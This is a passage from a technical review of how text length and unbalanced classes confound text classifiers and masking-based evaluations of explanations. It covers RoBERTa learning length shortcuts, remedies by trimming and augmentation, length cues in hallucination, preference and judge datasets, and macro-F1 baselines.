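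They used four datasets: Amazon reviews and Yelp reviews (positive or negative), MNLI, and QNLI, whose question-answer pairs are labelled "entailment" or "not entailment". From each training set, they removed examples until the classes no longer overlapped in length. For Yelp, they kept positive reviews of up to 127 tokens and negative reviews longer than that. The cut-off for Amazon was 92 tokens. For MNLI, they kept entailments of up to 31 tokens, neutral pairs of 32 to 45 and contradictions of more than 45. For QNLI, they divided the labels at 48 tokens.

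They split each test set by the same rule. The matching part contains the examples that follow it, such as short positive reviews and long negative ones. The reversed part contains all the others. When they trained RoBERTa on the original training sets, its accuracy on the two parts differed by at most 1.2 points, so the reversed examples are no harder in themselves. Training on the altered sets gave very different results:

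| Dataset | Original training, whole test set | Altered training, matching lengths | Altered training, reversed lengths | Altered training, whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 94.7% | 100% | 0% | 53.4% |
| Yelp | 97.6% | 100% | 0% | 56.0% |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 34.1% |
| QNLI | 91.4% | 100% | 0% | 46.3% |

RoBERTa evidently learned to count tokens and ignored the words, even in reviews, where words like "great" and "terrible" make the task easy. If the test data have the same imbalance as the training data, the model scores higher than a normal one, so an analyst might never notice the problem.

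The 13.3% on MNLI, which looks like an exception, may be an error. The MNLI cut-offs divide the data into three roughly equal parts, so about a third of the test pairs should follow the length rule. If RoBERTa got all of those right and 13.3% of the rest, it would score about 42% overall. The reported overall score of 34.1% would fit a reversed score of about 1%.

The last column also shows how well length predicts the label in the unaltered data, because a model that follows only the length rule is right on exactly the test examples that obey it. For the two review datasets, Baillargeon and Lamontagne chose the cut-off that made length most predictive, but the rule held for only 53.4% of Amazon's test reviews and 56.0% of Yelp's. This supports their view that most public datasets don't have the problem, though private ones in medicine and insurance may.

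They trained each model only once. Repeated runs would hardly change a gap of 100 points, but smaller differences are less certain.

### Overlap as a diagnostic

Real classes usually overlap in length, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne repeated the experiment with less extreme cuts. To get 50% overlap on Yelp, for instance, they kept positive reviews of fewer than 230 tokens and negative reviews of more than 90.

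| Dataset | Overlap in training data | Whole test set | Matching lengths | Reversed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92% (original) | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Amazon | 80% | 88% | 97% | 77% |
| Amazon | 50% | 70% | 98% | 38% |
| Amazon | 25% | 60% | 99% | 15% |
| Amazon | 0% | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Yelp | 88% (original) | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Yelp | 80% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| Yelp | 50% | 75% | 99% | 43% |
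| Yelp | 25% | 64% | 100% | 19% |
| Yelp | 0% | 56% | 100% | 0% |

They recommend overlap as a simple estimate of how badly length will affect a dataset. It's cheap to compute, because it requires no training, and it has a direct connection to accuracy. Suppose that two classes are equally common, and let p(n) and q(n) be the share of each class's texts that have n tokens. One natural definition of overlap is the area that the two distributions share:

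overlap = Σ min(p(n), q(n))

The best guess from length alone is always the class with the larger share at that length. It is right this often:

best length-only accuracy = ½ Σ max(p(n), q(n)) = 1 − overlap/2

The second equality holds because the smaller and larger shares at each length add up to p(n) + q(n), which sums to 2 over all lengths. An overlap of 92% gives an accuracy of 54%, and 88% gives 56%, close to the 53.4% and 56.0% in the previous table. Since mask tokens preserve length, the formula also indicates how accurate a model could be from length alone when every word is hidden.

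By this formula, length predicts the label correctly 60% of the time at 80% overlap. The words predict it correctly 95% of the time on Amazon, yet accuracy on Amazon's reversed reviews fell from 94% to 77%. The way the researchers cut the data may explain this. At the 80% setting, every Amazon training review shorter than about 40 tokens is positive and every one longer than about 200 is negative, so length alone determines the label at both ends. A natural dataset with the same overlap might have both classes at every length, in different proportions. Length would then never determine the label, and learning the words would help a model more. The table therefore probably overstates the harm a given overlap does in practice.

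### Which parts of the network learn length

Baillargeon and Lamontagne also tried to find out which part of RoBERTa picks up the cue. They divided the model into the embedding layer, which turns tokens and their positions into numbers; the 12 encoder layers, which combine those numbers; and the classification head, which produces the label. They then trained each part separately on data with no overlap.

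| Part trained | Whole test set | Matching lengths | Reversed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| Encoder layers | 56% | 100% | 0% |
| Classification head | 77% | 98% | 51% |

The encoder layers learned the length rule completely. The classification head, which can only use what the pretrained encoder already provides, did far better on examples with matching lengths than on those with reversed lengths, but still got half of the reversed examples right. RoBERTa's representation of a text must therefore contain both its length and something about its content before fine-tuning.

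Baillargeon and Lamontagne were surprised that the embedding layer learned nothing about length, since it encodes each token's position. But when only this layer was trained, the model scored about 55% on every part of the test, so the layer seems to have learned nothing about content either. Training it alone may not work, in which case the result is weak evidence about positions.

Several models have this problem. On Yelp with no overlap, the larger version of RoBERTa, Electra (which has a different pretraining method) and BigBird (which can take longer texts) all scored 100% on matching lengths and less than 3% on reversed ones. All three are encoder models that predate the current generation of large language models.

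### Trimming and augmentation

Length is easier to remove from a dataset than most artefacts because anyone can measure it exactly. Baillargeon and Lamontagne tested two ways of doing so. Trimming discards every training example whose length is outside the range that both classes share. Augmentation keeps all the examples and adds new ones, which RoBERTa creates by filling in masked words. To make longer versions of texts from the short class, they inserted mask tokens, adding about 15% to the length on average. To make shorter versions of texts from the long class, they replaced pairs of neighbouring words with single mask tokens.

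The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test sets:

| Dataset | Overlap before the remedy | No remedy | Trimming | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80% | 87.7% | 95.4% | 90.4% |
| Amazon | 50% | 70.3% | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Amazon | 25% | 60.0% | 94.7% | 69.2% |
| Amazon | 0% | 53.2% | Not possible | 62.8% |
| Yelp | 80% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 86.6% |
| Yelp | 50% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 73.9% |
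| Yelp | 25% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 79.1% |
| Yelp | 0% | 56.0% | Not possible | 69.0% |

After trimming at 25% overlap, the Amazon model trained only on reviews of roughly 70 to 85 tokens, yet it matched the 94.7% that RoBERTa had reached with the whole training set. Baillargeon and Lamontagne attribute this to pretraining, which lets a model learn the task from far fewer examples.

Trimming gives the classes the same range of lengths, but not necessarily the same distribution within it. This didn't matter much for Amazon and Yelp reviews, whose lengths were nearly balanced before trimming. In a dataset where the classes naturally differ in length, it would be safer to keep equal numbers of texts from each class at each length.

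Augmentation was less reliable than trimming. It helped in all four Amazon settings, but on Yelp it lowered accuracy by 7.8 points at 80% overlap and 0.7 points at 50%. Where both methods were possible, it helped much less than trimming, partly because it made the classes overlap only somewhat more, for example raising the overlap from 50% to 65% on Amazon. It is mainly useful when the classes have no overlap, because trimming would then leave no data.

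For a masking test, trimming has an advantage over the debiasing methods for hypotheses because it only has to be done once. Classes that start with the same lengths keep them however many tokens are masked, whereas a tester would have to reapply the debiasing methods at every masking level.

### Natural length cues in newer datasets

Some recent datasets have strong length cues that nobody put there on purpose. A clear example is in hallucination detection, the task of deciding whether a language model's answer contains false or unsupported statements. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) covers several datasets. In the one whose answers vary most in length, the paper reports hallucinations in 27% of the shortest fifth of one model's answers and 85% of the longest fifth.

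*HalluCXR* (2026) tests models that interpret chest X-rays. A predictor that used only the length of an answer to detect hallucinations reached an AUC of 0.843. This means it would rank a random hallucinated answer above a random clean one 84.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and the category of case raised the AUC only to 0.858.

In *HalluCXR*, the hallucination rate fell from 59.1% in the shortest fifth of answers to 34.6% in the next fifth, but was 97.3% in the longest. Short answers from one model, BiomedCLIP, raised the rate in the shortest fifth, so length partly indicates which model wrote the answer. The overlap between the length distributions of answers with and without hallucinations would show this kind of pattern, which a comparison of average lengths would miss.

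Longer answers have more room for mistakes, so some of the link between length and hallucination is real, but labelling methods can strengthen it. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines the common practice of calling an answer hallucinated if it shares too few words with a reference answer, as measured by the ROUGE score. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual threshold, whether or not they were correct, so their length practically determined their label.

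Length still predicts correctness when the labels are better. With correctness labels from GPT-4o mini, the average length of ten sampled answers gave an AUC of 0.721 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.713 for Mistral 7B, averaged over three question-answering datasets. The best purpose-built detectors reached 0.784 and 0.732, respectively.

Essay grading has a similar mixture of real and spurious signal. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared how strongly scores from people and from Llama 3.1 70B correlate with the number of words:

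| Dataset | Human scores | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (one overall score) | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS (three separate traits) | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE (six separate traits) | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On ASAP 2.0, essay length alone accounts for about half of the variation in human scores (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Length correlates less strongly with Llama's scores, which Kucia and colleagues interpret as a sign that Llama follows the grading criteria more closely, while people confuse length with quality. The data don't show whether this is right, because longer essays may be better developed, and any noise in Llama's scores would also weaken their correlation with length. Llama was not trained on these essays, so a model trained on the human scores could learn a much stronger link between length and score.

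### Long answer options

In multiple-choice questions, the relevant length is each option's length relative to the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, found 306 medical questions with images in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the rest. They used GPT-5.4 to even out the options with small edits, without changing the correct answer. Average accuracy fell by 6.58 points across 17 model configurations. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.47 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions harder, models should have chosen both kinds of wrong option more often. However, the edits may have made some wrong options more plausible as well as changing their length.

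Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, controlled the lengths from the start. Their models had to choose which of four descriptions fitted a picture. On pictures of birds, with no species names in the options, two of the models scored as follows:

| Options | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All long | 71.17% | 65.33% |
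| All short | 62.83% | 54.50% |
| Correct one short, others long | 45.17% | 54.50% |
| Correct one long, others short | 92.83% | 80.00% |

The difference between the last two rows is very large, but not all of it is bias. A long description has more details to check against the picture, so a long correct option is easier to recognize. A fairer test keeps the correct option short and lengthens only the wrong ones. GPT-4o's score fell by almost 18 points in this test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's did not change.

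Atabuzzaman and colleagues also found that the length bias grew when they blurred the pictures. Models apparently rely more on length when better evidence is missing, so masking, which also removes evidence, may have the same effect.

### Preference data and language-model judges

Reward models, which score answers during chatbot training, learn from pairs of answers in which someone chose one and rejected the other. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses a dataset in which chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and the two length distributions overlap almost completely.

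For pairs, though, overlap between the length distributions can be misleading. If every chosen answer were exactly 16 characters longer than the rejected one, the distributions would still look almost identical, but picking the longer answer would always be right. A better test is how often the longer answer in a pair is the chosen one. By that measure too, length has only a modest effect in this dataset.

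Reward models can still develop a strong preference about length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them wordier without adding substance, and preference models chose the padded version 60.1% of the time. To correct this, the researchers added training pairs in which the padded answer was rejected. This reduced the models' disagreement with human judgements about length by only 3.4 points, although it worked much better for vagueness and jargon.

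Attempts to remove a length bias can also overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers to maths problems, one correct and one wrong, then repeated the test with the correct answers padded to nearly three times their length. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance on the unpadded pairs but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, did worse when the correct answer was padded.

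Fein and colleagues corrected this by taking the average difference between a model's internal representations of padded and concise answers, and subtracting that component from each new representation. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The five models' average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Balancing lengths in the training data can do more harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which balancing lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people prefer the longer answer. Sometimes the longer answer is better because it is more complete, so a model that has learned to ignore length loses useful information.

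Developers also use language models as judges to choose the better of two answers. A judge that prefers long answers would add a length cue to its labels, but evidence conflicts on whether current judges have this preference. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. For every judge, the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011.

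Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of the same models on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called these ties. Subtracting the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one gives a score between −1 and 1:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
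|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The difference probably comes from the answer pairs. MT-Bench answers differ in quality, which gives a judge a better basis for choosing than length, while Soumik's pairs were meant to differ in little besides length. Still, correlations this close to zero are surprising, because more complete answers tend to be longer and judges ought to prefer them. All five of Soumik's judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of cases when the shorter one had been cut off. Neither result is conclusive, because Norman and colleagues used only one set of grading instructions and Soumik's sample is small. But a judge whose choices seem unrelated to length on ordinary answers may still favour the longer answer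 when the two differ in little else.

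## How do unbalanced classes affect scores on masked text?

If a model always predicts the most common label on masked text, its score depends on the metric and on that label's share of the texts. With two classes and a share of 80%, this majority-class baseline scores 80% in accuracy, but 44% in macro-F1 and zero in Matthews correlation.

### What the commonest label earns

F1 is a score for a single class. It combines precision (how many of the texts that the model puts in the class belong there) with recall (how many of the texts that belong there the model finds):

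F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Suppose that there are two classes and that the larger one contains a share p of the texts. A model that always predicts the larger class has an accuracy of p. Its precision for that class is also p, and its recall is 1 because it never misses a member. Its F1 for the larger class is therefore 2p/(1 + p). For the smaller class it is zero, since the model never finds any. The average is:

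macro-F1 = p/(1 + p)

In the IMDB film reviews, half are positive and half are negative, so p is ½ and the majority-class baseline is 33%, not 50%.

| Share of the larger class | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 0 |
| 64% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 0 |
| 95% | 95% | 49% | 0 |

The Matthews correlation measures how closely predictions and true labels vary together, so a model that gives every input the same label scores zero. (Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which counts as zero by convention.) This is why Madsen and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on masked fine-tuning, list a baseline of 0% for CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

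A model with no information about the input can guess at random or always give the same answer, and the two can get different macro-F1 scores. On IMDB, a model that flipped a coin for each review would score about 50% in both accuracy and macro-F1. If it instead always answered "positive", its accuracy would stay at 50% but its macro-F1 would drop to 33%. Part of a fall in macro-F1 can therefore come from the model giving one answer more often, even when masking has removed no further information.

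The formula can also be reversed to find the larger class's share of a two-class dataset, which is m/(1 − m) when the macro-F1 baseline is m. Madsen and colleagues reported baselines of 39% for Anemia, where the task is to tell chronic from acute anaemia in hospital records, and 45% for Diabetes. The larger class therefore makes up about 64% of Anemia and 82% of Diabetes.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) used earlier versions of both datasets and listed the number of test examples in each class. The larger class had 802 of 1,262 examples in Anemia (63.5%) and 1,295 of 1,614 in Diabetes (80.2%). Rounding explains why the Diabetes figure is a little below 82%, since any share between about 80.2% and 83.5% gives a macro-F1 that rounds to 45%.

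Baselines in different metrics are easy to misread. Madsen and colleagues' 2024 table gives baselines of 62% for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, and 39% for QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora. The larger class has about 62% of the examples in BoolQ and 64% in QQP, so the two datasets are similarly unbalanced. QQP's baseline is lower because it is in macro-F1 and BoolQ's is in accuracy, not because QQP's classes are more balanced.

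With K classes, the model still earns 2p/(1 + p) on the largest class and zero on the others, so:

macro-F1 = 2p/(K(1 + p))

Always guessing the same class gives a macro-F1 of 17% when there are three equal classes. The largest class in SNLI has 3,368 of 9,824 test pairs, so always guessing it gives an accuracy of 34.3% and a macro-F1 of 17.0%. The 2024 table labels SNLI's metric "Macro F1" but lists a baseline of 34%, which fits accuracy or micro-F1. Micro-F1 pools the answers for all classes before computing the score, and it equals accuracy when every text has exactly one label. The earlier paper on Recursive ROAR used micro-F1 for SNLI, so the "Macro F1" label is probably a mistake. The problem doesn't run through the whole table. For CB, a small NLI dataset with three classes, the listed macro-F1 of 22% implies that the largest class has about half of the examples, which is plausible.

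The table also lists an accuracy of 47% for RTE, even though RTE has only two classes and the larger one must contain at least half of the examples. The most common label in the training data was probably slightly less common than the other label in the test set, which has only 277 examples. If so, p in the formulas should be the test-set share of whichever label the model has learned to predict.

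### The class a model falls back on

A majority-class baseline describes a model's behaviour on masked text only if the model predicts the most common class when text is missing. Training on complete texts does not reward a model for doing this. When Madsen and colleagues fully masked the input of models with ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored below the majority-class baseline. A model's default class, the one it tends to predict when little of the text is left, can therefore differ from the most common class in the dataset.

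Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give an example from medical imaging in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their classifier correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but predicted "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image and left the tumour visible. They call this kind of systematic shift towards one class "missingness bias", and tested for it in images, text and tables.

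*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that similar text classifiers can have different defaults. It examines eight existing classifiers, one BERT and one RoBERTa model for each of four datasets. The datasets are SST-2 (a version of the film-review sentences), tweets about climate change, and two sets of online comments, from Wikipedia and Civil Comments, used for detecting toxic language.

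For each text, they ranked the tokens with integrated gradients and masked them one at a time, starting with the most important, until the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the average share of tokens they had to mask. If the prediction never changed, they counted the share as 100%, so the text added nothing to the score. They used 200 texts for each model. The last column below is calculated from the two before it and covers only the texts where the prediction changed.

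| Dataset | Model | Macro-F1 on full texts | Fidelity | Prediction never changed | Tokens masked before a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 91.0% | 49.1% | 35.0% | 24% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 92.0% | 45.5% | 35.5% | 29% |
| Wikipedia | BERT | 90.3% | 30.4% | 9.0% | 67% |
| Wikipedia | RoBERTa | 90.7% | 11.8% | 86.0% | 16% |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 83.6% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 14% |
| Civil Comments | RoBERTa | 83.0% | 5.0% | 94.0% | 17% |
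| Climate tweets | BERT | 65.0% | 67.8% | 5.5% | 28% |
| Climate tweets | RoBERTa | 74.6% | 72.2% | 14.0% | 16% |

The two Wikipedia models are almost equally good at the task, yet BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. This would be explained if the models default to different classes on masked text. In the data, 90.84% of the comments are not toxic. If RoBERTa defaults to "not toxic", its prediction should stay the same for about 91% of the comments, and the actual figure is 86%. If BERT defaults to "toxic", only the roughly 9% of comments it already labels toxic should keep their label, and the actual figure is 9.0%.

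The last column supports this account. A comment is often toxic because of a few words, so masking those words should quickly change RoBERTa's prediction to "not toxic", and the predictions that changed did so after only 16% of the tokens were masked. An ordinary comment has no such words. BERT's predictions changed only after two thirds of the text was masked, and by then the mask tokens themselves were probably causing the change. Where RoBERTa's predictions changed, the explanations seem to have identified the decisive words quickly. RoBERTa's overall score is low because so few of its predictions changed.

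This is an inference from the totals, and a breakdown by predicted class would test it better. Crothers and colleagues explain the gap more generally, arguing that heavily masked texts are out-of-distribution inputs and that each model reacts to them differently. They also found that masking changed RoBERTa's internal representations of the Wikipedia comments less than BERT's, which may partly explain why RoBERTa's predictions were so stable.

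Crothers and colleagues add that a low score here is arguably a good sign. Removing words from a harmless comment will rarely make it toxic, so a model that keeps predicting "not toxic" is behaving sensibly. They therefore advise against using masking scores to compare how interpretable different models are. Yoo and Qi had earlier done this and suggested that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT because it scored lower. Crothers and colleagues still consider the scores meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model.

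Default classes matter just as much for tests that track accuracy. If a model always gives its default answer when every word is masked, its accuracy equals the share of texts in that class. On the Wikipedia comments, that would be 91% for a model that defaults to "not toxic" and 9% for one that defaults to "toxic". The second model's accuracy would therefore drop much further by the time every word is masked, whatever the quality of the explanation.

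### Why comprehensiveness differs between classes

Comprehensiveness is the fall in a model's confidence when the important words are removed. Unbalanced classes also affect it when all the explanations come from one model. Suppose a sentiment model gives "negative" a probability of 80% when it sees only mask tokens. It is 95% confident that one review is negative and 95% confident that another is positive. An explanation of each review finds every word that mattered, and the tester masks them all.

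The model's confidence in "negative" for the first review falls from 95% to 80%, so the explanation's comprehensiveness is 0.15. The model's confidence in "positive" for the second falls from 95% to 20%, so that explanation's comprehensiveness is 0.75, even though the two explanations are equally good.

The average then depends on the mix of reviews. If a share q of them is positive, the average is 0.15 + 0.6q:

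| Positive reviews | Average comprehensiveness of perfect explanations |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.63 |

With equal numbers of each class, the average loss would be 0.45 for any default. If the model gave "positive" 80% on masked text, the two classes would swap losses, leaving the average unchanged. On unbalanced data, the average depends on the default. Suppose a dataset has 91% of its texts in one class, like the Wikipedia comments, and two models are 95% confident in all their predictions. If one model gives the common class 80% on masked text and the other gives it 20%, perfect explanations would average about 0.20 for the first model and 0.70 for the second.

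The default tends to make explanations of default-class predictions look too good on sufficiency (the loss when only the selected words remain, so lower is better) and too bad on comprehensiveness. For the negative review, an explanation that selected no words would leave the model at 80%, for a sufficiency of 0.15, which looks good. For the positive review, the same empty explanation would score 0.75. A tester who sees good sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness in one class should suspect the default before drawing conclusions about the importance measure.

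All of these figures hold only if masking moves the model's output towards its default and no further. Real models don't always behave this way. Crothers and colleagues describe a model that gave a phrase about "beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered this to 71.7%, but masking two more words, so that only "words" was left, raised it to 94.8%. Comprehensiveness therefore falls from 0.27 with three words masked to 0.04 with five, even though the model has fewer words to use.

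Their SST-2 results suggest that this is common. SST-2's two classes are almost equally frequent, so if masking only ever moved predictions towards a fixed default, about half of the predictions should never have changed. But only 35% of BERT's and 35.5% of RoBERTa's stayed the same throughout. Some predictions of the default class must have flipped along the way, unless the default varies from text to text, for example with length. The 15 and 75 points in the example are therefore better treated as a guide to the direction of the bias than as strict limits.

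### Reporting by class

One remedy is to report a separate score for each class. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) shows how much averaging across classes can hide. The study used time series, such as sensor readings, where the tester replaces measurements instead of words. Its score compares replacing the most important measurements first with replacing the least important first. Zero means the order made no difference, and higher scores are better.

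They also propose an adjusted score that penalises differences between classes. With two classes, it is:

adjusted score = average − ½ × |score of class 1 − score of class 0|

If the sample has equal numbers from each class, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class scores. In one test on the FordA dataset, measurements were replaced with zeros in the order given by an occlusion method, which hides parts of the series and measures how the output changes. The average score was 0.205 and the adjusted score was −0.001. One class must therefore have scored about 0.41 and the other practically zero, so the average doesn't describe either class.

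Baer and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned to associate the replacement values with one of the classes, which would make that class its default. But a gap between classes can also reflect a real difference in how well the explanations work. In a 2025 follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues built eight balanced datasets in which they knew where the informative part of each series was. The classes differed only in how strong or how long the informative pattern was. In seven of the eight, the importance measures located the pattern better in the class where it was stronger or longer.

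The explanations were therefore really better for one class, but often that wasn't the class with the better masking scores. In four of the datasets this comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers replaced 60 measurements in one class and only 30 in the other, to match the length of the pattern. Still, a gap in masking scores isn't enough to tell whether the explanations are better for one class or the model just predicts that class by default when text is masked. Recording the model's prediction on fully masked text would at least reveal the default.

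Separate class scores are also less precise because each is based on fewer texts. In a random sample of 200 Wikipedia comments, only about 18 would be toxic.

### Rebalancing the data

Testers can also rebalance the data, but the effect depends on which data they change. Using equal numbers of each class in the test sample keeps the class mix from skewing the average, but it doesn't change the model's default. In their time-series experiments, Baer and colleagues used 300 test examples from each class and still found a gap between the classes.

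Rebalancing the training data keeps class frequency from biasing the model toward one class, but it doesn't train the model to handle mask tokens. Crothers and colleagues warn that even a model for a balanced two-class task may respond differently to masking in each class. Balancing the Wikipedia comments by removing non-toxic ones would also discard more than 80% of the data, and the explanations would then describe a different model from the one people use.

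Jain and Wallace provide some evidence from text that importance measures can behave differently by class even when the classes are nearly balanced. They measured agreement between attention and leave-one-out separately for each class, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. On tweets about medicines, where only 12% reported a side effect, agreement was 0.40 for the rare class and 0.29 for the common one. On balanced film-review sentences, the two classes were almost the same (0.33 and 0.34). But on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, which were also nearly balanced, agreement was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. These figures compare two importance measures and don't show whether either is faithful.

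Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs without changing the data or the model. Their method, MCal, learns a linear adjustment to the model's class scores that brings its predictions on masked inputs as close as possible to its predictions on the complete inputs. It worked best with a separate adjustment for each masking level. MCal reduced the shift towards one class on medical questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, and also on images and tables, and it often did better than fine-tuning the model on masked inputs. It requires access to the model's scores, which some commercial models don't provide, and may overfit when there are many classes.

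A correction like this should make different models more comparable, but it can't make the classes symmetrical. When every word is masked, the texts differ only in length, which gives the adjustment so little information that it can at best assign each class a probability close to its overall share. For the Wikipedia comments, both BERT and RoBERTa would end up at about 91% "not toxic". From a starting confidence of 95%, a non-toxic prediction could then drop by only about four points, while a toxic one could drop by 86. Masked fine-tuning should have the same effect, since it teaches the model the class shares directly. Both methods replace an arbitrary default with one that is reasonable but still unbalanced, so a tester with unbalanced data would still need to report the classes separately.

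## What can a model still predict when every token is masked?

The fully masked score is a model's performance when every maskable token is hidden. If this score is above the majority-class baseline, the model must be using information that the masking leaves in place, so the score is an easy way to detect shortcuts.

Madsen and colleagues measured it for all eight datasets in their study of Recursive ROAR. They used RoBERTa and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text token by token. They trained both models on fully masked texts, so the test inputs were not out-of-distribution, and averaged the scores over five runs:

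| Dataset | Majority class | LSTM, fully masked | RoBERTa, fully masked | LSTM, full text | RoBERTa, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 39% | 39% | 41% | 88% | 86% |
| Diabetes | 45% | 45% | 45% | 81% | 76% |
| IMDB | 34% | 33% | 33% | 90% | 95% |
| SST | 33% | 33% | 33% | 82% | 94% |
| SNLI | 34% | 67% | 71% | 78% | 91% |
| bAbI-1 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| bAbI-2 | 19% | 16% | 17% | 68% | 100% |
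| bAbI-3 | 19% | 20% | 18% | 60% | 81% |

The scores are macro-F1 for the first four rows, micro-F1 for SNLI and accuracy for bAbI. In the artificial bAbI tasks, the model reads a short passage and answers a question that depends on one, two or three of its sentences.

On seven of the datasets, both models score within three points of the baseline. On SNLI, both score about twice the baseline. Masking the whole premise there lowers the LSTM's score by only 11 points, compared with 57 points for masking a whole IMDB review.

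### Why SNLI stays so high

Madsen and colleagues write that the length of the text is the only information left at 100% masking. This is true of the four single-text datasets, but in SNLI they mask only the premise, so the model can still read the whole hypothesis. They give this as the reason for the high score on SNLI.

The hypothesis-only scores of about 70% support them, since they account for nearly all of the fully masked score.

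The two set-ups differ in one way, because a fully masked premise still shows its length. Length alone should be almost useless, since each premise has one hypothesis per label, and so premises of any given length go with all three labels about equally often. It could help in combination with the hypothesis, because a nine-token hypothesis is more likely to contain added details if the premise has eight tokens than if it has 30. But RoBERTa's 71% is only about a point above its hypothesis-only score, so either premise length adds very little or the difference is variation between training runs.

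A visible secondary sequence isn't always a shortcut. In bAbI the question stays visible, yet both models' accuracy falls to the baseline, because asking where somebody is gives no hint of the answer. The small shortfalls from the baseline on bAbI-2 are probably harmless. When several answers are about equally common, a model that predicts a different one from the baseline will get a slightly different score.

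### Does length matter in these datasets?

Madsen and colleagues conclude from the same table that length has little relevance in these datasets. But the scores depend only on which label the model chooses, and a cue such as length can change the label probabilities without changing that choice.

Suppose 80% of the records in a dataset belong to the larger class. Half of the records are long and half are short, and the larger class makes up 65% of the long records and 95% of the short ones. The best guess from length alone is always the larger class, so even a perfect length-only model would have the same accuracy as the majority-class baseline. But length is still quite informative, with an AUC of 0.73 for telling the classes apart, and using it lowers the log loss (a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability) from 0.50 to 0.42.

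A cue like this can affect a masking curve before the last step. Say that masking has left one word visible, which is twice as common in the smaller class, and that the word and the length are unrelated within each class:

| What the model uses | Probability of the larger class without the word | With the word | Prediction with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length information | 80% | 67% | Larger class |
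| The text is long | 65% | 48% | Smaller class |
| The text is short | 95% | 90% | Larger class |

Record length would affect comprehensiveness even with every token masked. If the model starts out with 0.97 confidence in the larger class, masking every word lowers that confidence by 0.32 on a long record and by 0.02 on a short one.

How well the table rules out length as a cue therefore depends on class balance. In Diabetes, where the larger class has about 82% of the records, a given length would have to be between four and five times as common in the smaller class to change the best guess. In Anemia, the figure is about 1.8 times. Length could therefore be a fairly strong cue in Diabetes without changing the scores.

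The evidence is much better for IMDB and SST, because their classes are almost equal in size and even a slight difference in length between them would change the best guess. A model that used a weak length rule to classify 52% of the reviews correctly would also have a macro-F1 of about 52%, as long as it gave both answers about equally often. The actual macro-F1 was 33%, which means that both models gave practically every text the same answer. Training might miss a very weak length cue, but the models would almost certainly have learned a strong one.

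The medical records average about 2,200 tokens, but RoBERTa reads at most 512, and Madsen and colleagues cut off the rest. Once masked, a record of 600 tokens and one of 6,000 therefore give RoBERTa identical inputs. Its 45% on Diabetes suggests that RoBERTa could not use length there, but it is almost no evidence about whether the length of the original records predicts the label. The LSTM is the better test because it read longer inputs, and it matched the baseline on both medical datasets.

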